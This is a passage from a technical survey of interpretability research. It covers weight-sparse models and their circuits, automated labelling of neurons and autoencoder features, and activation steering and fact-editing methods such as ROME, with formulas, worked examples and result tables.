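The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must decide whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string, and in another, whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Ablating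 only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to select the position it attends to, and copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this explanation leaves out most of their connections, but a person could still list them all.

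A circuit for counting nested brackets allowed a stricter test. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while stray opening brackets in a comment should make it close too many. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the complete model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Few interpretability studies correctly predict errors on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation, as this one did.

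Gao and colleagues studied three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. They had to clean up the bracket circuit manually, removing a few redundant nodes and rescaling others to compensate. In more complex tasks, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### The price of readable weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

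Within that limit, setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, because each neuron has fewer connections, but it takes more compute to train.

To learn about ordinary, dense models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translation layers, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that a bridge can carry some concepts between models, but they don't show that the two models compute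 those concepts in the same way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to the smallest possible unit, a single weight. They removed one MLP weight at a time, and a language model described the places in the text where the predictions changed most. They then put the weight back only where the description applied:

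recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

If a description is good, restoring the weight where the description applies should give a recovery near 1, and restoring it everywhere else should recover almost nothing. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it where the description applies reduces the rise to 2, the recovery is 0.8. A weight passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, the recovery elsewhere was at most 0.25, and the description covered no more than half the text.

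| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison, and sparsity clearly helps. But about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled in OpenAI's model had no short description that held up. Many of these weights hardly affect the output. Among weights with larger effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a short description that held up.

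### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| Model it explains | An existing one | The sparse model, or a dense one indirectly through bridges |
| Faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights, but the choice of which parts matter is approximate | The units belong to the model, but the choice of which ones form a circuit is approximate |
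| Search cost | Training a decomposition and an importance network, then 2,000 to 4,000 optimisation steps for each prompt studied | Training a new model at 100 to 1,000 times the usual cost, then 256 pruning runs for each task |
| Readability | About 150 parts for one pronoun | 12 nodes for closing a string |

The last row exaggerates the difference. The tasks and models differ, and the sparse circuits passed an easier test, which kept everything outside the circuit at its average. Gao and colleagues accept that these circuits would not fully pass stricter tests, which replace each omitted node with values from other texts. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part circuit also looked complete until an adversary could vary the parts outside it.

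Yan and colleagues compared sparse training with their own factors in GPT-2 Small, using the same number of nonzero weights for each. Both had nearly the same loss, although the factors needed less than 1% as many training tokens. Circuit sizes were similar on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing circuits made from the factors hurt performance, but removing the sparse model's circuits barely did. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's approach, because the sparse model in this test had only about 68% of its weights at zero, a far smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and had no limit on its activations.

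Decomposition is the more direct choice for questions about a particular existing model. It can show that one attention rule runs through several heads and identify the piece of the weights that carries it. Activation units can show the rule's effects but do not divide the weights in this way. Sparse training suits questions about how a network could carry out a task at all, because a researcher can follow every connection in a circuit and work out where its method should fail. The bracket experiment suggests that researchers can apply such a result to ordinary models by predicting a failure from the sparse circuit, then checking whether the dense model makes the same mistake.

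## Judging whether people can understand the units found

A search produces a list of units, such as neuron 2069 or feature 6510, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to. Researchers usually have a language model do this. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces the practice to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 recorded which texts activated the MLP neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then tried to predict the neuron's activity from the label alone. Bills and colleagues scored each label by how closely the predicted activity matched the actual activity.

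### How a label gets its score

Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the judge predicts the unit's activation on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Detection takes less compute, because the judge only has to pick out the texts that activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the unit.

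Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, use detection:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and record where the unit is active.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini the texts with the highest activations, plus some drawn at random with stronger ones more likely, and ask for a label. Marks show the active words.
3. Assemble 14 unmarked texts: two with the highest activations, two more drawn in favour of strong ones, and ten drawn at random.
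4. Give a judge the label and the shuffled texts, and ask which ones activate the unit.
5. Score the label by the share of correct answers.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 texts out of 10,000. The 20 strongest all name a capital city, while the other 80 name smaller towns and activate the unit weakly. A model that sees only the strongest texts will probably write "capital cities". If 25 of the 10,000 texts name a capital, and the unit is active on 20 of those, then:

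precision = 20/25 = 0.8

recall = 20/100 = 0.2

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. This label misses four-fifths of the unit's activity but can still score well on the 14 texts. If none of the ten random texts activates the unit or names a capital, and the judge recognises the two strongest texts and one of the other two, the score is 13/14, or 93%. A judge that answered "none of them" every time would score 71%.

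A researcher can test the label on random texts alone, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes, to see whether it explains the unit's whole range of activation. But the judge has little to predict on random text when a unit is seldom active, so this version of the test probably underrates such units. Sampling equal numbers of weak, medium and strong activations would reveal the problem in the example more directly.

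### Neurons and features compared

Features have scored higher than neurons in most published comparisons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons and found that the features' activity was significantly easier to predict from labels. The researchers also examined 50 of each by hand, and most of the neurons responded to several unrelated contexts. Karvonen and colleagues also found that features scored higher than neurons in Gemma 2. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder features score higher still.

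Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with autoencoder features for factual knowledge, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a dataset of facts called ParaRel. The neurons were ones that an earlier method had linked to particular facts, and the features were the most active ones from public autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini predicted each unit's activity, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

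Features from the residual stream after the MLP block averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the neurons' score. One fact can activate 20 or more neurons, many of them weakly, which lowers the neurons' average. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored units one at a time. The most active neurons stayed below 0.4, while the most active features reached about 0.7.

They then tested how specific the units were. They fed the models batches of 2,591 facts, raising the share of facts about five chosen relations from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were active even at 0%, and their average activation hardly changed between 60% and 100%.

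Features also had the larger effect in the ablation test, where setting the selected features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as ablating the neurons. This comparison is less even than the one on labels, because the features came from the residual stream, which carries the output of all earlier layers as well as the MLP block. Features taken from the MLP block itself had only a slightly smaller effect, so the difference in location explains little of the gap. However, ablating features this way replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and errors in that reconstruction can lower the probability by themselves.

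The label scores are good evidence that a person can describe a typical feature more easily than a typical neuron, but they are not evidence that the model uses that feature in its computation.

### Scores on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more clearly in the smallest ones.

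As a control, they replaced every word's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. That feature is easy to label accurately, even though the network has learned nothing.

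Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts, but in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They present the measure as a rough indicator of abstractness, since a feature could respond to many unrelated tokens.

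Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on one layer of Pythia-1B and found that features from the trained model scored only slightly higher than those from an untrained one. Their other tests distinguished the two models better, especially one that checks whether single features match labelled concepts such as a person's profession. A high label score can rule out a unit that responds to many unrelated things, but it can't show that training produced the unit. The partly random dictionaries described earlier are further evidence of this limit.

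### Texts that should activate a feature

Labels come from texts on which a feature is active, so they say nothing about similar texts on which it is silent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this gap without using labels at all:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest.
2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them.
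3. Run the model on the new texts and see whether the feature is active.
4. Divide the number of texts that activate it by the number written.

A feature that is active on seven of the ten new texts has a sensitivity of 0.7. Sensitivity resembles recall, but a badly worded label cannot lower it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

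Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the usual measure, the label score, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Most features did well, so the result is a reason to check the features that matter to a conclusion rather than to distrust them all.

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. The averages leave out rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the texts. These made up 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the averages across all features could be quite different.

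The new texts might also have been poor imitations. Human raters checked this by comparing 102 texts with a feature's known examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The raters included at least one author, but the blinding makes bias less likely.

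### From readable units to a readable circuit

Understanding a circuit with hundreds of parts takes a lot of work even when every label is perfect. Researchers could make sense of the 257-neuron circuit for the Dallas question only after sorting some of its neurons into groups. They can't tell from the labels alone which neurons do the same job, which oppose each other, or which steps the answer depends on. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours.

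Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and the labelling. For each neuron in a circuit, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word:

input attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contributionⱼ = a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for word i, and yⱼ is the logit of possible next word j. Ordinary labels rely on the text near where a neuron is active, but in Llama 3.1 8B the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain only the neurons in the first three layers.

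Two neurons belong in the same group if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. If A is the similarity of their inputs and C the similarity of their outputs, the combined score is 2AC/(A + C), with negative similarities counted as zero. Two neurons with A = 0.9 and C = 0.1 score 0.18, while a plain average would be 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. At most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposed effects, compared with 10% to 14% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

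Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs separately, and the score is again the correlation between predicted and real values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. For inputs, the expert averaged 0.779 and the language model 0.774. For outputs, the expert averaged 0.648 and the language model 0.812. The comparison favours the language model, because it got 20 attempts at each description and the scoring program kept the best one.

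The complete system sorted the neurons for a set of such questions into 64 groups. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off another group, labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city, made the model answer "Texas". Both effects fit the labels, though most groups had little effect on their own. Arora and colleagues also used the system on a jailbreak and found groups of neurons that changed how often the jailbreak worked.

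Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature in a graph and then sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the unstated state or country. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a judge could match a feature to its group 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. But the people may have used information that the score doesn't account for, such as features' positions and connections in the graph.

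Groups of features can score well without explaining much about how a model works. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 sums, only 12 of the 1,885 group names mentioned any arithmetic mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the question. A judge still matched features to these groups correctly 87% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The groups were coherent, but reading them would have revealed almost nothing about how the model adds.

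The same method placed 60% of transcoder features in a group but only 22% of MLP neurons, which suggests that many neurons in a circuit have no simple description. The neuron graphs were more than three times as large, so they probably included more marginal units. Even so, in one case the transcoder version had a group for Vermont, the step between Burlington and Montpelier, and the neuron version did not.

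### What people can do with an explanation

In these studies, people mostly rated texts or wrote labels. Those tasks can show whether a label is accurate, but not whether an explanation helps anyone. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges tend to agree with people about whether labels are accurate. Barez and colleagues proposed a test in which people predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation. This test would have revealed the arithmetic failure, because a reader who knows only that some features respond to the digit 4 cannot predict which sums the model will get wrong.

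The audits of planted behaviours come closer to a test with human users, because an investigator had to use the tools to find the behaviour. However, most of the investigators were language models.

### Labour before, during and after the search

Units that are easy to search for tend to take readers more work to understand. The table compares the effort at each stage, assuming the researcher already has a behaviour and suitable prompts.

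| Unit | Before the search | During the search | Interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | No training | Very little computing | Hard to say more than where information is, so usually a finer search follows |
| Attention head | No training | Little computing | Someone must study what the head attends to and what it carries, which may be several things |
| MLP neuron | No training | Heavy if patched one by one, light with gradients | Much labour: many neurons, often without a clear label |
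| Autoencoder or transcoder feature | Heavy computing, unless a public dictionary exists | Light with gradients | Less labour per feature, but labels, missed cases and reconstruction errors need checking |
| Trained subspace | Much thought: a hypothesis and matched inputs that test it | Training at each place searched | The hypothesis supplies the label, and the labour goes into checking that the model uses the subspace |

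Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens. They needed only 7,000 training examples to build a subspace that separates facts about cities and Nobel laureates, but they had to know in advance which facts to separate. An autoencoder's dictionary can also be reused for many questions, whereas each new concept needs a new subspace.

Automatic labelling has made neurons a more practical alternative to features. Scoring labels for 1,000 features took Karvonen and colleagues about nine minutes on one graphics card, so labelling the few hundred neurons in a circuit now takes little computing time. Neurons need somewhat more care because in many models their activations can be negative as well as positive, and Patel and colleagues had to describe the two signs separately. For a single behaviour in a model without a public dictionary of features, tracing neurons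 and using a language model to group them will usually cost less than training an autoencoder. A team that expects to ask many open-ended questions about one model has more reason to train the autoencoder, since a larger share of its features will have labels a person can use.

Labels that take little effort to produce also let researchers search far more circuits than anyone could read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most interesting, and read those. Two seemed informative. In one, the sentence was about a highway and didn't mention water, but features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork". The model went on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead, but the researchers would need to intervene on the river features to find out.

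## Changing behaviour by acting on one part of the model

Once researchers have found a unit, they can use it to change what the model does. They can steer the model by altering its activations while it runs, but the effect ends when they stop. For a lasting change, they can edit the weights at a chosen site.

### How steering and editing work

Most steering methods add a fixed vector to the activation vector at one layer:

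h′ = h + λv

Here v is a direction and λ sets the strength. The direction can come from labelled texts, for instance by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. It can also be the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. Other methods scale a unit that is already active. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as o′ = αo, where o is the value of a neuron, feature or head. An α of 0 ablates the unit, and an α above 1 amplifies it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead hold a feature at a fixed value and add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

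Methods for editing facts treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of Lionel Messi's move from Barcelona to Inter Miami. The key is the set of neuron activations inside the block at the last token of "Lionel Messi". Gradient descent finds a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", and the editor then changes W so that the old key produces the new value:

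(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

The smallest change that does this exactly is:

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

ROME, the best-known editing method, makes a rank-one change of this kind. It uses statistics about other subjects' keys to reduce the change's effect on those subjects. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

If editing one part of a model changes its answer, the engineer has shown control over that answer. This doesn't show that the model normally uses that part, or explain how it reaches its answers. The edit may override the model's own computation or act through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. For example, scaling one neuron switched Llama between naming a state and naming its capital, but didn't reveal how the model finds the capital. Mueller and colleagues note that any edit that changes behaviour trivially meets the standard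 of faithfulness.

### An edit that spreads too far

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it places Paris in Italy. The key for Paris, k, is (1, 0), and the key for Marseille is (0.8, 0.6). Because k has length 1, the formula above changes the block's output for another key k′ by (v* − Wk) × (k · k′). For Marseille, k · k′ is 0.8, so the block's output for Marseille changes by 80% of the change made for Paris.

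Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, define scores that detect this. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p* is its probability afterwards, then:

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The first uses the edited subject, and the second uses a similar subject whose answer should stay the same. Both equal 1 for a perfect edit. Suppose "Italy" starts with a probability of 0.02 for both cities and rises to 0.99 for Paris and 0.80 for Marseille:

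rewrite score = 0.97 / 0.98 = 0.99

neighbourhood score = 1 − 0.78 / 0.98 = 0.20

The edit changed its target but was not selective. It scores 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.78), or about 0.55, on the ratio that Barez and colleagues proposed. Testing reworded questions about Paris would not reveal this problem, because they keep the same subject and so produce similar keys.

### Where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, along with causal tracing, a method for choosing which layer to edit. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that they no longer identify the subject. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. On average,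 the largest effects in MLP blocks came from early and middle layers, at the subject's last token. ROME therefore edits a layer in that range, such as layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J. Its edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at nine different layers. Many facts seemed to lie in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6, where its average rewrite score was 99%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

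ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute to the residual stream. Tracing did identify the right position in the text, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

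Later work suggests choosing the layer by trial. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer for every fact in five datasets, using three models. A single fixed layer usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact, with accuracy mostly above 0.95. The exception was the WikiBio dataset, where the fixed layer reached 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for the best layer for each fact and 0.69 and 0.68 for layers chosen by tracing. This comparison favours the fixed layer, because they picked it using the test facts. They report that layers picked on a separate dataset also work well on new facts.

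Park and Jo studied the same question in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again identified the subject's last token and early and middle MLP blocks. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edits directly.

Tracing is still common. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a run of consecutive layers in each of six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines it with a direct comparison of eight ranges of layers on 1,000 facts. The choice of layers sometimes makes little difference. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in traced layers, and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Edits to layers chosen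 for each input generalised slightly less well than the other two kinds on the paper's main test.

Tracing may be more useful for knowledge that takes several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tracing the formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J and instances of the rules to layers 13–15. Its method edits the two groups of layers separately. Hase and colleagues studied only simple facts and warned that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

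### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on a task that depends on selectivity. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

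The team traced each classifier's decisions to a circuit of autoencoder features, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They read the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They also tried retraining the classifier on the same biased data after the ablation.

They abandoned the matching test with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the labelled test data to find the 55 or 43 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, which gave neurons an advantage. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy on profession.

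| Model and units ablated | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, none | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Pythia, features chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, the same features, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, none | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, neurons chosen with labels | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
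| Gemma, features chosen by people | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, the same features, then retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. The neurons that contributed most to detecting gender also helped to identify the profession, so they were not selective.

The result may not hold for neurons inside MLP blocks, which did much better in later work on circuits. Ablating equal numbers of units also favours features, since a behaviour usually involves far more neurons than features. But ablating more neurons would not have helped if each neuron also carried information about profession.

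### Steering towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods could add a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to a model's answers, rather than remove something as in the debiasing task. They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels of public autoencoder features. Methods that needed training data got 144 example texts per concept.

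The model answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept, at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to pick the best strength and five to score it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues separately measured how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

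| Method | Average steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that changes activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | Not tested |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with small additions to the weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
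| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Main direction of differences between pairs of texts | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Steering vector trained on the answers | 0.026 | 0.912 |

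Although the linear probe was among the best detectors, it was among the worst tools for steering. Suppose neuron 1 carries a concept plus some noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. The best detector subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the noise, which gives the direction (1, −1). Steering along that direction would also change neuron 2, which the concept never affects. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen steer with a feature's decoder direction rather than its encoder direction.

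Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the features' low score. The automatic labels often describe single words, and a method can't add the right concept if the label misdescribes the feature.

### Choosing better features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many features respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". By contrast, amplifying a layer 22 feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

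To find features of the second kind, they amplify each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote become more likely. This output score is:

S = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked such word, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers.

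Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for these layers, so about three-quarters of the improvement over the published figure at layer 31 came before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part. The filter also drops concepts whose features score badly, while the published scores of the rival methods cover every concept. Selection helps, but less than these figures suggest. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports further gains from choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

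Jørgensen and Hansen blame weak steering more on the features' labels than on the features themselves. They relabelled features using the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the published LoRA result, though not as well as prompting. Selecting features without the output score made little difference. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also did better with them than with the old labels. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the features now included the concept almost as well as prompting did.

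In a more recent comparison, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many features into one steering vector. It first chose the features whose average activation differed most between good and bad examples of the desired behaviour. Because a dictionary may split one concept among several features, it then replaced some of these with lower-ranked features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the best ones. The table gives success rates for changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and handling conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge.

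| Method | Llama 2 7B: conflicts, sentiment, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts, sentiment, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38%, 38%, 63% | 41%, 39%, 63% |
| Difference in means | 64%, 45%, 68% | 60%, 42%, 71% |
| Linear probe | 65%, 48%, 71% | 42%, 45%, 63% |
| Features with the largest differences | 68%, 60%, 81% | 58%, 47%, 74% |
| The same method with similar features included | 69%, 63%, 85% | 60%, 47%, 74% |

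Features clearly beat the supervised directions in Llama, but in Gemma the lead was smaller and disappeared for knowledge conflicts. This doesn't overturn AxBench, because Liu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features, steered with many at once and didn't compare them with a prompt. The highest-ranked features were also not always the best to steer with. When Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the 32 sets made this way did better than the top 100.

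### Side effects and how to test for them

In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method. In earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the concept itself less likely to appear properly in the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled" damage to the model, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research. In Llama, steering the features with the largest differences raised success on sentiment from 38% to 60%, but lowered the fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98. Choosing features by how much information they carried about the behaviour raised success further, to 66%, with a smaller drop in fluency, to 4.26.

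A fair comparison therefore needs more than each method's best result on the target. Plotting success against damage at several strengths shows whether one method is more successful at every level of damage or was only applied more strongly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) similarly recommends comparing methods at strengths that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

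To test whan edit is selective, a researcher needs tasks closely related to the target as well as unrelated ones. An edit about Paris should be tested with questions about Marseille, and a change to gender with questions about profession. Park and Jo point out that scores on neighbouring facts mean little without the scores from before the edit, because the model may never have known those facts. For unrelated abilities, *Moir* uses six benchmarks that include general knowledge, school mathematics and programming, and compares the results with each model's scores before editing. A random change of similar size is also a useful control, because any disturbance may lower a score.

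Testing whether an edit generalises requires new kinds of output as well as new wordings. About 98% of the answers in CounterFact, the standard editing benchmark, are a single token for one of the diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, so a researcher who used only that benchmark would have missed a fault in the editing method. Edits with one-token answers worked, but success fell sharply as the answers grew longer. The method computed each edit using only a completely blank answer, whereas the model fills in a long answer in stages. Including partly filled answers in the computation restored much of the lost performance.

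Editing a model can also make the units used to analyse it out of date. *Circuit-Diff* reports that a transcoder trained on the original model fitted the edited model much worse as the number of edits grew, so the study made only one edit per model. After larger changes, a researcher should check that a feature still describes the model before relying on its old label.

### When a prompt or fine-tuning works better

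A prompt is the best first choice for getting an instruction-following model to express a concept that words can describe. Prompting had the highest average score in AxBench, and its lead was larger in the 9B model than in the 2B model. It still did better than feature steering in the replies to AxBench that improved feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants the result.

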